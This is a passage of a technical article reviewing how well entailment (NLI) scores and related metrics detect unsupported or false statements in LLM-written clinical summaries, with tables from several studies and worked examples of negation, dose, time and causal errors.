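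Lamarche and colleagues later used three sets with more balanced labels. ACI-NH contains statements from LLM-written summaries of doctor-patient conversations, in which clinical experts marked errors. Medec-UW contains sentences from clinical notes, and medical students inserted errors into half of them. Hall-Gen-DI contains LLM-written summaries. The paper describes their sources as patient notes in one place and as abstracts in another. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for factual and non-factual items, before and after fine-tuning on MedHal.

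| Model | ACI-NH | Medec-UW | Hall-Gen-DI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B (general) | 0.54 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.98 | 0.50 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B (general) | 0.62 → 0.63 | 0.95 → 0.98 | 0.65 → 0.63 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B (medical) | 0.34 → 0.37 | 0.79 → 0.90 | 0.54 → 0.27 |
| MedLlama3-8B (medical) | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.62 → 0.62 |
| HallOumi-8B (claim checking) | 0.44 → 0.64 | 0.83 → 0.98 | 0.46 → 0.69 |

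On MedHal's own test set, all of these models gained between 0.13 and 0.53. On ACI-NH, which contains an LLM's own errors, only HallOumi clearly improved. The gains were more consistent on Medec-UW, whose inserted errors contradict other parts of the note, much like the false statements in MedHal. This suggests that the models mainly learned to find the kind of error they were trained on. HallOumi may also have gained so much because, before fine-tuning, it labeled almost everything in MedHal's test set as factual.

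OpenBioLLM and MedLlama3 are both built on Llama3-8B, so the table also shows the effect of general medical training. Before fine-tuning on MedHal, MedLlama3 beat Llama3-8B on two sets and matched it on the third, while OpenBioLLM scored well below Llama3-8B on two. The effect of medical training therefore depends heavily on how the developers did it.

All five of these models are LLMs. The only encoder in the comparison is PubMedBERT-NLI, which was pretrained on biomedical articles and then fine-tuned on MNLI and MedNLI. It scored 0.41 on ACI-NH, 0.68 on Medec-UW and 0.43 on Hall-Gen-DI, where random guessing would score about 0.5. Input length may partly explain these scores, since a transcript can exceed the encoder's limit. The results show that training on MedNLI is not enough to make an encoder a reliable checker. Whether that training helped is unclear, because the comparison has no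 version of the same encoder trained on MNLI alone. Adams and colleagues came closer to testing this when they compared medically adapted metrics with clinicians' annotations of hospital summaries.

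## How closely do entailment scores agree with clinicians?

In the most detailed comparison, a 2023 study by Adams and colleagues, entailment scores agreed only moderately with clinicians, and no better than a simple count of copied words did. The summaries it evaluated came from the Longformer Encoder-Decoder, an older text generator built for long inputs, so the exact figures may not hold for text by current LLMs. Newer studies cover more recent systems but test entailment less directly.

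### How the clinicians marked errors

Adams and colleagues trained the Longformer on about 82,000 admissions to a New York hospital, then used it to summarize the stays of patients from the HIV clinic, who often have several other illnesses. They picked 29 summaries that differed in how much they copied from the notes. These summaries contain 245 sentences in total and draw on 703 notes.

The researchers highlighted the conditions, drugs, procedures and actions (such as "discharged to home") in each summary, about 27 per summary. Six clinicians looked for each element in the notes and marked 18% of them as one of three types of error. For two of the types, they also marked whether the error was critical, meaning it could harm the patient's treatment.

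| Error type | Meaning | Share of elements | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect details | the element is in the notes, but the summary gets something about it wrong, such as a dose | 11% | 57% |
| Missing details | the element is in the notes, but the summary leaves out something important about it | 3% | 37% |
| Not in notes | the element has no source in the notes | 4% | not rated |

Outright inventions thus made up only about a fifth of the errors. The mix may differ for LLMs. Adams (2024) found in *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* that fine-tuned versions of Mistral and Zephyr were highly prone to inventing medical entities.

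### From marked errors to a correlation

For each of the 245 sentences, Adams and colleagues computed a human error rate, the share of the sentence's elements with any error. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between this rate and each automatic score. This correlation is 0 if there is no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 if the relationship is perfectly linear.

The four statements about the invented note show how this works. The entailment scores are the illustrative ones from before.

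| Generated statement | Elements | Errors | Human error rate | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient received ceftriaxone and azithromycin. | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| The patient reported chest pain. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| The patient has type 2 diabetes. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |
| The patient received ceftriaxone and vancomycin. | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The correlation here is −0.98. It is negative because high scores go with low error rates. Adams and colleagues report agreement as a positive number, so 1 would be perfect agreement.

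The researchers tested two entailment models: the version of SummaC with a learned layer, trained only on general text, and SciFive, a biomedical model fine-tuned on MedNLI. They also tested coverage, the share of a sentence's words that appear in the source, and averaged it with each metric after putting both on a common scale. For comparison, the table includes the general versions of two other metrics. CTC estimates how many words in a sentence are invented, and BARTScore measures how probable the sentence is under a language model, given the source.

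| Metric | Correlation alone | Correlation with coverage added |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.457 | – |
| Entailment, SummaC | 0.453 | 0.524 |
| Entailment, MedNLI-trained | 0.450 | 0.535 |
| CTC | 0.507 | 0.522 |
| BARTScore | 0.539 | 0.542 |

A correlation of 0.453 means the score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the error rate (0.453² = 0.21). Even if the 245 sentences were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.35 to 0.55, so the differences between the first three rows are negligible. The entailment figures are also slightly inflated, because Adams and colleagues report each metric using whichever method of selecting source sentences worked best on these same annotations.

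The two entailment models nearly tied, but this doesn't show that medical training is useless, because their outputs took different forms. SummaC returned a continuous score, while the MedNLI-trained model returned only a label, which Adams and colleagues coded as 1 for entailment, 0 for neutral and −1 for contradiction. This coding has the drawbacks of both hard labels and subtracting the contradiction probability.

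Entailment gained more from coverage than the other metrics did, which suggests that it measures something besides copying. We can estimate how much. If two standardized scores correlate with the error rate at $r_1$ and $r_2$, and with each other at $r_{12}$, their average correlates with the error rate at

$$r_{\text{combined}} = \frac{r_1 + r_2}{\sqrt{2(1 + r_{12})}}$$

For SummaC, $r_1 = 0.453$, $r_2 = 0.457$ and the combined correlation is 0.524, so $r_{12}$ is about 0.51. With coverage held constant, SummaC's score then correlates with the error rate at about 0.29. The same calculation for the MedNLI-trained model gives 0.31. These estimates are rough because they assume ordinary standardization and the same selection of source sentences with and without coverage. They suggest that entailment scores contain information about errors that a word count lacks, but much less than the raw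 correlation of 0.45 implies.

### Copying as a confounder

Extractiveness, the degree to which a text copies its wording from the source, is a confounder. Sentences with more copied wording had fewer errors, so any score that rises with copying will correlate with the clinicians' annotations, even if it doesn't measure whether statements are true.

Suppose an LLM adds a fifth statement about the invented note, "Creatinine was 1.1 on admission". Four of its five words appear in the note, so its coverage is 0.80, but the statement is false because 1.1 is the value at discharge. The correct statement about ceftriaxone and azithromycin has a coverage of only 0.50. If the shared words cause an NLI model to score the false statement at 0.90, the agreement in the earlier example falls from 0.98 to 0.54. In a set of summaries with few such errors, this weakness would hardly affect the correlation.

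On average, the Longformer's summaries took 95% of their words from the source, compared with 88% for the clinicians' summaries. Their density, a measure that gives extra weight to long copied passages, was 39.12, compared with 12.04 for the clinicians' summaries. The metrics in the study that correlated most with copying also tended to agree most with the clinicians. Adams found a similar link between metrics and copying in another model's hospital summaries, where density had a correlation of 0.35 with BARTScore and 0.52 with BERTScore, which compares texts by their embeddings.

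This helps explain why medical training appeared to make the metrics worse. Adams and colleagues compared general versions of BARTScore, CTC and entailment with versions at two levels of medical adaptation. The average correlation with the error rate fell from 0.501 for the general versions to 0.478 with partial adaptation and 0.468 with full adaptation. But the general versions depended more on copying, which helped them on this test. Among the quarter of sentences with the least copying, BARTScore's correlation was 0.30 for the general version and 0.42 and 0.43 for the adapted ones.

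This reversal could be due to chance, since a quarter of the sentences is only about 61, and it concerns BARTScore rather than entailment. But it fits the expectation that a checker needs medical vocabulary when it can't rely on matching words. Adams and colleagues argue that medical adaptation will probably be critical for LLM summaries, which tend to reword more. A hospital that tests a checker should therefore report the checker's agreement with clinicians separately for copied and reworded sentences.

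They also tried to build a metric that depends less on copying. They averaged several metrics that had agreed well with the clinicians but were less tied to coverage, then trained a medical encoder to predict the average from a summary sentence and its source text. The new metric's correlation with the error rate was 0.564, the highest of any single metric, and rose to 0.573 with coverage added. The best earlier combination had a correlation of 0.547, and the gain over it was not statistically significant (p = 0.081).

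### How much of the record to compare

The amount of source text mattered more than which of the better metrics was used. The table shows correlations with the human error rate across 42 versions of the metrics, some based on entailment and some not.

| Source text given to the metric | Average number of sentences | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, by gain | 1.1 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
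| Embeddings, by gain | 1.8 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Word overlap, top five | 5.0 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Embeddings, top five | 5.0 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Best section | 13.2 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Shared concepts | 15.3 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Whole record, cut to fit | up to 921.2 | 0.09 | −0.17 | 0.46 |

When the metrics compared each summary sentence with about one source sentence, even the worst metric agreed somewhat with the clinicians. When they used as much of the record as they could take, average agreement fell almost to zero, although at least one version still reached 0.46. With a whole section of a note, the best version agreed with the clinicians as well as any version did with a single sentence, so some metrics handle longer inputs better than others.

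Copying may also explain part of this pattern. The shortest selection is the source sentence that shares the most words with the summary sentence. If the summary copied that sentence, the metric compares two nearly identical texts and gives a high score. Selecting by word overlap can therefore make almost any metric partly a measure of copying. Adams and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on reworded sentences alone, where a single matching sentence might be less useful.

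### Agreement by type of error

Adams and colleagues also correlated the scores with each error type separately. Excluding the metric they had trained on the average of the others, entailment did best on incorrect details, CTC did best on elements that were not in the notes, and every metric did poorly on missing details.

The study's strongest evidence for entailment scores is their result on incorrect details. These errors were the most common type, and more than half were critical. They were also harder to detect by counting words. Coverage had a correlation of 0.249 with incorrect details, compared with 0.391 for elements not in the notes. An invented drug usually adds a new word, while a wrong date or a drug paired with the wrong illness may not. Entailment may have done better here because NLI training data contains many contradictions of this kind.

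Coverage had almost no correlation (0.021) with missing details. Entailment scores can miss these omissions because an incomplete statement can still follow from the notes. In one of the study's examples, the summary included a patient's admission to the infectious disease service but left out the reason, which was spitting up blood. A perfect entailment checker should give this statement a high score, although a clinician could find it misleading.

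A single correlation for "any error" doesn't show these differences. BARTScore had the highest such correlation among the existing metrics, but a hospital that worries mainly about wrong doses and dates might still prefer an entailment score.

### Did the constrained decoder just copy more?

The confounder matters for the results of Mehenni and Zouaq, whose ontology-constrained decoding raised average groundedness from 0.83 to 0.90. Part of the decoder's ranking is a similarity score,

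$$S = 10 \times \text{ROUGE-2}(b, N)$$

where $b$ is a candidate text, $N$ is the clinical note and ROUGE-2 measures how many two-word sequences they share. Mehenni and Zouaq included it because they wanted short answers that resembled the note's own wording.

Copying could raise the groundedness score because copied values are correct more often, which would be a genuine improvement. The NLI model may also score copied values higher than equally correct reworded ones, in which case part of the increase comes from the measurement. Mehenni and Zouaq had no human labels, so we can't separate the two effects from their scores.

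To settle the question, clinicians would judge whether the note supports each of the same values, without knowing which decoding method produced it. The researchers would also record each value's coverage. If the clinicians found more supported values under constrained decoding, the improvement would be real. If the entailment scores differed between methods but the clinicians' labels did not, the difference in scores would come from the wording. Comparing values with similar coverage would then show whether the ontology contributes anything beyond copying. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 83% against 90% supported, the clinicians would need to label about 370 values per method.

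An easier test, which needs no clinicians, would be to set the factor of 10 to zero. This would remove the reward for copying and leave the ontology's part of the ranking intact. If the gain in groundedness disappeared, that would show it came from the similarity score, but not whether the copied values were more accurate.

### Ranking answers to patients' questions

Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026), in *Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses*, tested whether automatic metrics can rank whole systems. They collected 2,800 answers, each under 75 words, from 28 AI systems responding to 100 questions about hospital stays. Each system received the question and an excerpt from a clinical note. Three medical students rated every answer on whether it answered the question, whether it used the note and whether it used general medical knowledge.

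The study compares rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The 28 systems form 378 pairs. A tau of 0.39 means the metric put about 70% of these pairs in the same order as the raters did, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The metric closest to an entailment score was AlignScore, which uses an encoder trained partly on NLI data. The table shows how well some of the metrics ranked the systems on answering the question. Of the two values, one comes from adding up the ratings and the other from giving more weight to raters who seem more reliable.

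| Metric | Text compared with the answer | Tau, added ratings | Tau, weighted ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | clinician's answer | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | clinician's answer | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| AlignScore | clinician's answer | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | essential note sentences and question | −0.39 | −0.38 |
| SARI (shared words and phrases) | essential note sentences and question | −0.40 | −0.43 |

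AlignScore ranked the systems better than chance, but worse than BERTScore and slightly worse than counting shared words. It also trailed BERTScore on the use of medical knowledge, with taus of 0.35 and 0.40 against 0.48 and 0.55. With only 28 systems, a tau has a standard error of roughly 0.13 when two rankings are unrelated, so gaps this small are not conclusive.

The negative values also point to the problem with copying. Low ratings on this criterion went mostly to answers that rephrased the note without addressing the question. Such answers closely resemble the note, so metrics that compare answers with the note rank the wrong systems first. For use of the note, SARI's correlation with the ratings was between 0.55 and 0.66, higher than any other metric's.

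None of this tests groundedness as defined here. An answer counted as using the note if the note supported at least one of its claims, so an unsupported claim did not count against it on that criterion unless the note refuted that claim. Ranking systems is also easier than judging statements, because errors on single answers partly cancel out over 100 questions. Soni and Demner-Fushman caution that automatic metrics are more reliable for comparing systems than for judging individual answers.

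How well BERTScore agrees with experts also varies between studies. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, BERTScore had a rank correlation of 0.406 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.758 for a GPT-4 judge. But in *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, a pilot study, BERTScore agreed with experts better than LLM judges did.

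### Finding unsupported sentences in LLM summaries

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested entailment scores more directly, on summaries by the LLM Llama-3.3-70B. They set a cutoff for each score so that, on average, at most about 15% of summaries would contain an unflagged unsupported sentence. The better a score separates supported from unsupported sentences, the fewer sentences they have to flag to reach this target.

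| Source of the summary | Average source sentences | Unsupported summary sentences | Flagged, DeBERTa NLI | Flagged, AlignScore | Flagged, BERT embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 7.9 | 6.6% | 40.2% | 34.9% | 44.1% |
| Doctor-patient conversations | 52.0 | 4.4% | 48.3% | 66.3% | 86.0% |
| MIMIC hospital notes | 115.3 | 6.1% | 61.2% | 58.7% | 84.8% |
| Biomedical articles | 169.3 | 4.4% | 49.3% | 20.2% | 55.1% |
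| Private hospital records | 358.5 | 8.5% | 74.2% | 76.8% | 94.9% |

For the MIMIC notes, the NLI model had to flag 61.2% of the sentences although only 6.1% were unsupported, so at most one flag in ten was correct. GPT-5-mini, used as an LLM judge, had to flag only 8% to 24% of the sentences across the five sets. The NLI model still beat the embedding score on every set, so entailment seems more useful than general similarity for finding unsupported sentences. However, similarity to a clinician's answer worked better for ranking systems.

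The clinical sets with longer sources needed more flags, which fits Adams and colleagues' finding that more source text lowers agreement. Longer summaries also contain more that a score can miss, so source length may not be the only cause.

These labels came from GPT-5, not from clinicians, and GPT-5-mini may have an advantage because it belongs to the same model family. Two clinicians checked 46 of the documents. For unsupported sentences in the MIMIC summaries, GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians about as well (F1 of 0.48) as they agreed with each other (0.44). For the conversations, it agreed with them less well (0.56) than they agreed with each other (0.80). Disagreement between clinicians limits how well any score can agree with them.

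Agreement also depends on how strictly the checker's standard for "supported" is applied. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), an LLM judge that accepted only literal support flagged 35.2% of the content of notes generated from 100 doctor-patient conversations, while human annotators flagged 10.4%. The judge rejected "postprandial pain" where the patient had said "pain after I eat", and "lisinopril" where the patient had used the brand name Zestril. When instructed to allow such rewording and clinical inference, it flagged 9.1%. A literal test can therefore greatly overstate errors, although the similar totals don't prove that the judge and the annotators flagged the same statements. An NLI encoder can't be instructed this way, so its standard for support depends on its training data.

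Poor agreement also makes small improvements in a score hard to interpret. Williams gave LLMs extra research abstracts when they summarized clinical trials, and the mean entailment score rose by 0.0125 across 1,800 pairs of summaries. The rise was probably not due to chance (p < 0.0001). But a score that agrees only loosely with human judgment could rise by this small amount without any drop in invented claims, for example if the new summaries kept closer to the wording of the trial records.

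## Which clinical errors can an entailment score miss?

An NLI model can give a false statement a high entailment score because it mishandles a hedge, a number, a date or a cause. Even perfectly accurate entailment scores would miss some errors, because a statement can follow from the notes and still be false or misleading. Evaluators also disagree about whether it is an error to include a diagnosis that the notes imply but never state.

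The table gives an example of each kind of misreading. Two examples alter the invented note, one by changing "with pneumonia" to "rule out pneumonia" and the other by adding a sentence about the patient's father.

| Error | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Denies chest pain. | He had chest pain. | contradiction |
| Uncertainty | 74-year-old man, rule out pneumonia. | He had pneumonia. | neutral |
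| Dose | Started ceftriaxone and azithromycin. | He received 1 g of ceftriaxone daily. | neutral |
| Time | Creatinine 1.8 on admission, 1.1 at discharge. | His creatinine was 1.8 at discharge. | contradiction |
| Wrong person | Father had lung cancer. | The patient had lung cancer. | neutral |
| False cause | Started ceftriaxone and azithromycin. Creatinine 1.8 on admission, 1.1 at discharge. | The antibiotics lowered his creatinine. | neutral |

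All six hypotheses should get a low score, but each shares words with its premise and most are medically plausible, which can raise the score.

### Tests with planted errors

Few studies report how well NLI encoders detect each type of clinical error. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a DeBERTa NLI model on sentences from chest x-ray reports, with the original report as the premise. On 7,085 planted factual errors, the model's AUROC was 0.961, so it nearly always scored an unchanged sentence above an altered one. The paper breaks down results by error type only for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities without generating text. Jev's AUROC on the same errors was similar, at 0.968, so its results are a rough guide to how well the NLI model detects each type.

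Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *CuraView*, planted seven types of error in discharge summaries and fine-tuned an LLM, Qwen3-14B, to find them. The table shows F1 scores by error type for 50 patients who were not in the training data.

| Planted error | Example | F1 before fine-tuning | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | admission on 1/5 becomes 1/15 | 0.632 | 0.625 |
| Vital sign | blood pressure 120/80 becomes 180/120 | 0.514 | 0.600 |
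| Medication | aspirin 81 mg becomes 325 mg | 0.381 | 0.594 |
| Test result | glucose 96 becomes 196 | 0.081 | 0.482 |
| Diagnosis | pneumonia becomes tuberculosis | 0.095 | 0.278 |
| Negation | no history of diabetes becomes a history of diabetes | 0.109 | 0.154 |
| Invented event | an appendectomy that never took place | 0.058 | 0.111 |

The fine-tuned model detected 90.9% of all the planted contradictions, so the low scores for individual types probably reflect errors it detected but misclassified, as well as errors it missed.

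Planted errors are also easier to detect than errors an LLM makes itself. In the x-ray test, every unchanged sentence appeared word for word in the premise, whereas real summaries reword their sources. Typos, repetitions and similar slips barely lowered the NLI model's scores (AUROC 0.618), so it was not simply matching strings. But the test doesn't show whether the model can distinguish a correct paraphrase from a wrong one.

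Some test cases don't contain the error they are supposed to. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) includes a clinician's comments on faulty test cases. In one, the "altered" report was identical to the original. In another, the planted size error only changed "Normal heart" to "Normal heart size".

The mix of errors also differs. When Ye and colleagues ran their detector on 25 summaries by the medical LLM Meditron-7B, it flagged 45 sentences and labelled 38 of them as invented facts, the error type with the lowest F1 in the table. No clinician checked those labels, so the proportion is uncertain.

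### Negation and uncertainty

A single word such as "denies" can reverse a statement without changing the rest of its wording. Models usually detect a plain reversal. Jev had an AUROC of 0.977 for planted negation errors and caught 92% of them at a threshold of 0.5.

Less direct wording causes more trouble. Jev wrongly found a contradiction between a report of a left pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and a statement that there was no evidence to suggest its absence. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite general summaries in seven ways meant to preserve their meaning. An NLI model found more contradictions after the rewrites that added negation than after most of the others. GPT-4o could have changed the meaning, or the NLI model could have misjudged the rewrites, and the paper does not treat the higher rate as proof of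 factual errors.

"Rule out pneumonia" is harder because in medicine it means that clinicians suspect pneumonia and are testing for it. A model trained on everyday text might wrongly accept "He had pneumonia" as entailed because the premise names the disease, or "Pneumonia was excluded" because of the words "rule out".

LLMs sometimes report a suspected diagnosis as confirmed. *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) describes a note in which a scan showed a possible benign tumor, perhaps of nerve tissue, and the pathology result was pending. The LLM's summary reported the pathology result as a benign neurogenic tumor. Nearly every word of that diagnosis is in the note, so a checker has to detect that the note mentions it only as a possibility.

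A checker can also be too sensitive to hedges. In *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025), a medical NLI model labeled "no risk" and "low acute risk" as contradictory, although other measures rated the answer as correct. The reference answers in such tests may set too loose a standard, since a clinician could well want to know whether the risk is low or absent.

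### Doses, units and laboratory values

A small change to a number can change its clinical meaning. "Creatinine 1.8" and "Creatinine 1.1" look almost the same to a model that compares texts, but only the first suggests a kidney problem. Jev detected planted changes to measurements with an AUROC of 0.971, but the test contained only 67 such changes.

An added number is harder to detect than a changed one. The invented note gives no doses, so "1 g of ceftriaxone daily" is unsupported. A model may still label it as entailed because the drug matches, the dose is common for adults, and nothing in the note contradicts it.

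Differences in units can make an entailment score too low or too high. The note gives creatinine as 1.8 without a unit, which in the US usually means mg/dL. Many other countries use µmol/L, and 1 mg/dL equals 88.4 µmol/L. "Creatinine was 159 µmol/L on admission" is therefore correct (1.8 × 88.4 = 159), although 159 is not in the note. "Creatinine was 1.8 µmol/L on admission" copies the number but gives a level far below the normal range. A model that relies on matching numbers would score the wrong statement higher.

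A number from the source can also be applied to the wrong thing in the summary. In the tumor case, the note mentions headaches that began 10 days earlier, but the summary describes a 10-year-old boy. Checking only that each number in the summary appears in the source would miss this error.

Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, avoid entailment models for this reason among others, and check the parts of each fact separately. Their software turns the summary and the record into facts of the form

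$$p = (e, a, v, t)$$

where $e$ is a clinical entity such as a drug or test, $a$ is an attribute such as "prescribed" or "measured", $v$ is the value and $t$ is the time. It pairs each fact in the summary with the most similar fact in the record, then applies fixed rules for numbers, times and negation. On 3,786 facts from 104 summaries, the precision was 0.89 and the recall 0.82. A hospital could run such rules alongside an NLI model, at least for doses and laboratory values, where the fields are easiest to extract.

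### Time

"His creatinine was 1.8 at discharge" takes every detail from one sentence of the note but pairs the creatinine value with the wrong time. A reader who believed it would think the patient went home with impaired kidney function.

The four-part facts make the error detectable. The summary contains (creatinine, measured, 1.8, discharge), and the record contains (creatinine, measured, 1.8, admission) and (creatinine, measured, 1.1, discharge). The summary's fact differs from each of the record's facts in one field, so the software can detect the error whichever one it compares. This only works if the software extracts the time correctly, which is difficult when a note uses an expression such as "post-op day 3".

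Time errors had the highest F1 before fine-tuning in Ye and colleagues' test, but their example changes an admission date, which a checker can compare with a single entry in the record. Detecting a true value that has been moved to the wrong day is a different problem from detecting a changed admission date. Fine-tuning didn't improve their F1 for time errors, which they attribute partly to having only 210 training examples of this type.

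Whole documents can also be out of date. One patient in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* had three discharge summaries from separate admissions, each with its own list of diagnoses. A diagnosis from an earlier list has support in the record but may be the wrong answer to a question about the latest stay. The NLI model can check the timing only if the hypothesis specifies the stay.

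### The wrong person

Notes also describe relatives, mostly in the family history. If the invented note included "Father had lung cancer", the statement "The patient had lung cancer" would be neutral, because the father's cancer doesn't show whether the son had it too. A model could still give the statement a high entailment score, since the disease matches and most sentences in a patient's record are about the patient.

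Splitting the record can make it impossible to detect when a generated statement attributes a relative's illness to the patient. Many notes list relatives' illnesses under a heading, such as "Family history: lung cancer, stroke". If the software separates the heading from the list, the premise becomes "lung cancer, stroke". A reader would normally take those words in a patient's record to describe the patient, so even a very good model would accept the false statement that the patient had lung cancer. Keeping the section heading with every sentence prevents this.

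There is little measured evidence on wrong-person errors. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), which uses LLMs to turn psychiatric records into timelines, lists the person concerned among the properties that rewriting must preserve, along with negation, uncertainty, doses, severity and conditions such as "if". Its evaluation found 21 errors unrelated to dates and times among 15,891 events, so wrong-person errors affected at most 0.13% of events. This rate doesn't show whether an NLI model would have caught them.

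### Two facts and a false cause

Suppose a note says that a patient received antibiotics and his creatinine fell. The sentence "The antibiotics lowered his creatinine" adds a causal claim that the note doesn't make. Fluids or recovery from the infection could explain the fall.

Splitting the sentence into atomic facts can hide the false causal claim. If an LLM divides it into "He received antibiotics" and "His creatinine fell", the note supports both facts, but the false link between them is lost. The splitting prompt has to tell the LLM to keep causal claims as separate facts.

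Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, tested six LLMs on causal claims. In one example, 8 of 20 wounds had healed two weeks after treatment with an antibacterial cream, and the hypothesis was that the cream speeds up healing. There was no comparison group, so the result doesn't support the claim. One response included this objection, but another accepted the claim because 40% of the wounds had healed. The models averaged 49% accuracy on causal claims, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 77%. Yet when the researchers asked directly whether a result without a comparison group proves that a treatment works, every model except the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, was right at least 95% of the time.

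The 49% can't be read as a rate of wrongly accepted claims. The template labels unsupported causal claims as contradictions, although the discussion treats "neutral" as a correct answer to the wound example. Either label is fine for a groundedness score, because only "entailment" would count an unsupported claim as grounded.

This matters even more for the study's lowest result, 4% accuracy on combinations of drug, dose and illness. One premise describes a woman with severe kidney disease taking a dose of metformin that is unsafe for her, and the hypothesis lists the expected benefits. One response was "neutral", which counted as wrong but would have produced a suitably low entailment score. The benchmark also has only ten examples per task, and all six LLMs date from 2025 or earlier.

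### What a perfect NLI model would still miss

Even a model that labelled every pair correctly would accept a mistake copied from the notes, as in the earlier example of the wrong kidney. Jullien and colleagues want NLI systems to detect errors in the premise too. In some of their pairs, a clinician in the premise makes a diagnosis that the other findings contradict, and the correct label for that diagnosis is "contradiction". LLMs' accuracy on these and related pairs was between 8% and 33%, partly because they tended to accept the stated diagnosis. That is a failure in a diagnostic aid, but a groundedness score is meant to treat the note as true.

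An entailment score can also miss misleading omissions. "His creatinine was 1.8 on admission" follows from the note, but without the improved discharge value, it suggests that the kidney problem may have persisted. A doctor relying on it might reduce the dose of a drug unnecessarily. Piya and Beheshti acknowledge that their system, which looks for unsupported text, doesn't address subtle omissions. Completeness measures can detect that the discharge value is missing, but not that its absence changes how the reader understands the admission value.

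Conflicting notes cause a more basic problem. Jullien and colleagues use a formal definition in which a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation where the premise is true. A premise that contradicts itself is not true in any situation, so it entails every hypothesis, including both "He had chest pain" and "He had no chest pain".

Their example is a patient who weighs 150 kg with a body mass index of 17. The index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters, so this patient would have to be almost 3 meters tall ($\sqrt{150/17} \approx 2.97$). They propose giving each assertion a credibility value, based on its source and medical plausibility, and rejecting the less credible one. If neither is clearly more credible, the label should be neutral.

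Scoring methods that keep only the highest entailment score across source sentences don't detect when those sentences contradict each other. For example, if a nurse's note records that a patient reported chest pain but the doctor's note says "Denies chest pain", then "He had chest pain" and "He had no chest pain" could both score close to 1, because one source sentence supports each. A summary should mention the disagreement, and a checker that also kept the highest contradiction probability would flag both statements for review.

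Finally, an entailment score doesn't measure how harmful an error could be. "He is 75" and "His creatinine was 11 at discharge" both contradict the invented note, so both should score near 0. The wrong age hardly matters, while a creatinine of 11 would mean kidney failure. According to Ye and colleagues, clinicians in the large evaluation of generated notes described earlier classified 44% of the hallucinations as critical.

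Huang and colleagues compared an entailment-based error count with radiologists' counts. The entailment-based count adds up the probabilities that each generated statement lacks support in a doctor's report and that each statement in the doctor's report is missing from the generated one. On 100 reports, this count had a Kendall correlation of 0.337 with the number of all errors, but only 0.162 with the number of clinically significant ones. Counting the findings in both reports gave 0.123. On a larger set of 624 reports, the drop was smaller, from 0.323 to 0.276.

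Weighting errors by severity is an obvious remedy, but it isn't easy to automate. When the researchers weighted Jev's count by its own ratings of significance, the count's correlation with significant errors on the 100 reports rose from 0.343 to 0.396, which could be due to chance, and its correlation with all errors fell by 0.129. The LLMs in Jullien and colleagues' study often confused how frequent a side effect was with how dangerous it was. A safer starting point would be a clinician-written list of high-risk items, such as allergies, anticoagulant doses and the side of an operation.

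### Does a clinical inference count as support?

Piya and Beheshti take the strict view. Their system, AgenticSum, has an LLM summarize a note, flag unsupported phrases and rewrite them. Under the flagging prompt, a statement counts as entailed only if the document states it explicitly and unambiguously. The LLM may not use clinical knowledge, common sense or guesses about what the author meant, and anything that requires inference counts as not entailed. In the prompt's sample answer, "history of diabetes" is not entailed because the document doesn't mention diabetes.

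This rule is much stricter than the usual definition of entailment, which lets a reader combine the text with general knowledge. It would reject the MedNLI pair in which raised ALT and AST entail abnormal liver tests. In the tumor case, the checker correctly flagged the invented age and the premature diagnosis, but it also flagged "male", giving the reason that the note didn't specify the patient's gender, even though the note refers to the patient as "he".

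In a survey with three cases, 23 people rated the severity of hallucinations from 1 to 5. Average ratings fell from 3.7–4.1 for ordinary LLM summaries to 1.9–2.1 after AgenticSum's revisions. The study does not specify a medical degree for most of the raters, and they were asked only about unsupported content. The results suggest that the revisions removed hallucinations, but do not show how many useful inferences were also removed.

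*Beyond Literal Summarization*, published in April 2026 by the research group of Augnito, a company that sells software for clinical documentation, argues against such rules. Its subject is the visit note that an LLM writes from a conversation between doctor and patient. Such a note is supposed to translate everyday language and draw conclusions, so a literal checker will count good clinical writing as hallucination. The paper proposes this classification:

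| Tier | What the patient says | What the note contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | has a headache | headache | supported |
| 2a. Paraphrase | has pain after every meal | postprandial pain | supported |
| 2b. Drug name | takes Glucophage | metformin | supported |
| 3. Inference | has burning stomach pain and takes antacids | likely peptic ulcer disease | supported |
| 4. Overreach | has no family history | family history of diabetes | hallucinated |
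| 5. Contradiction | denies alcohol | an alcohol-related problem | hallucinated |

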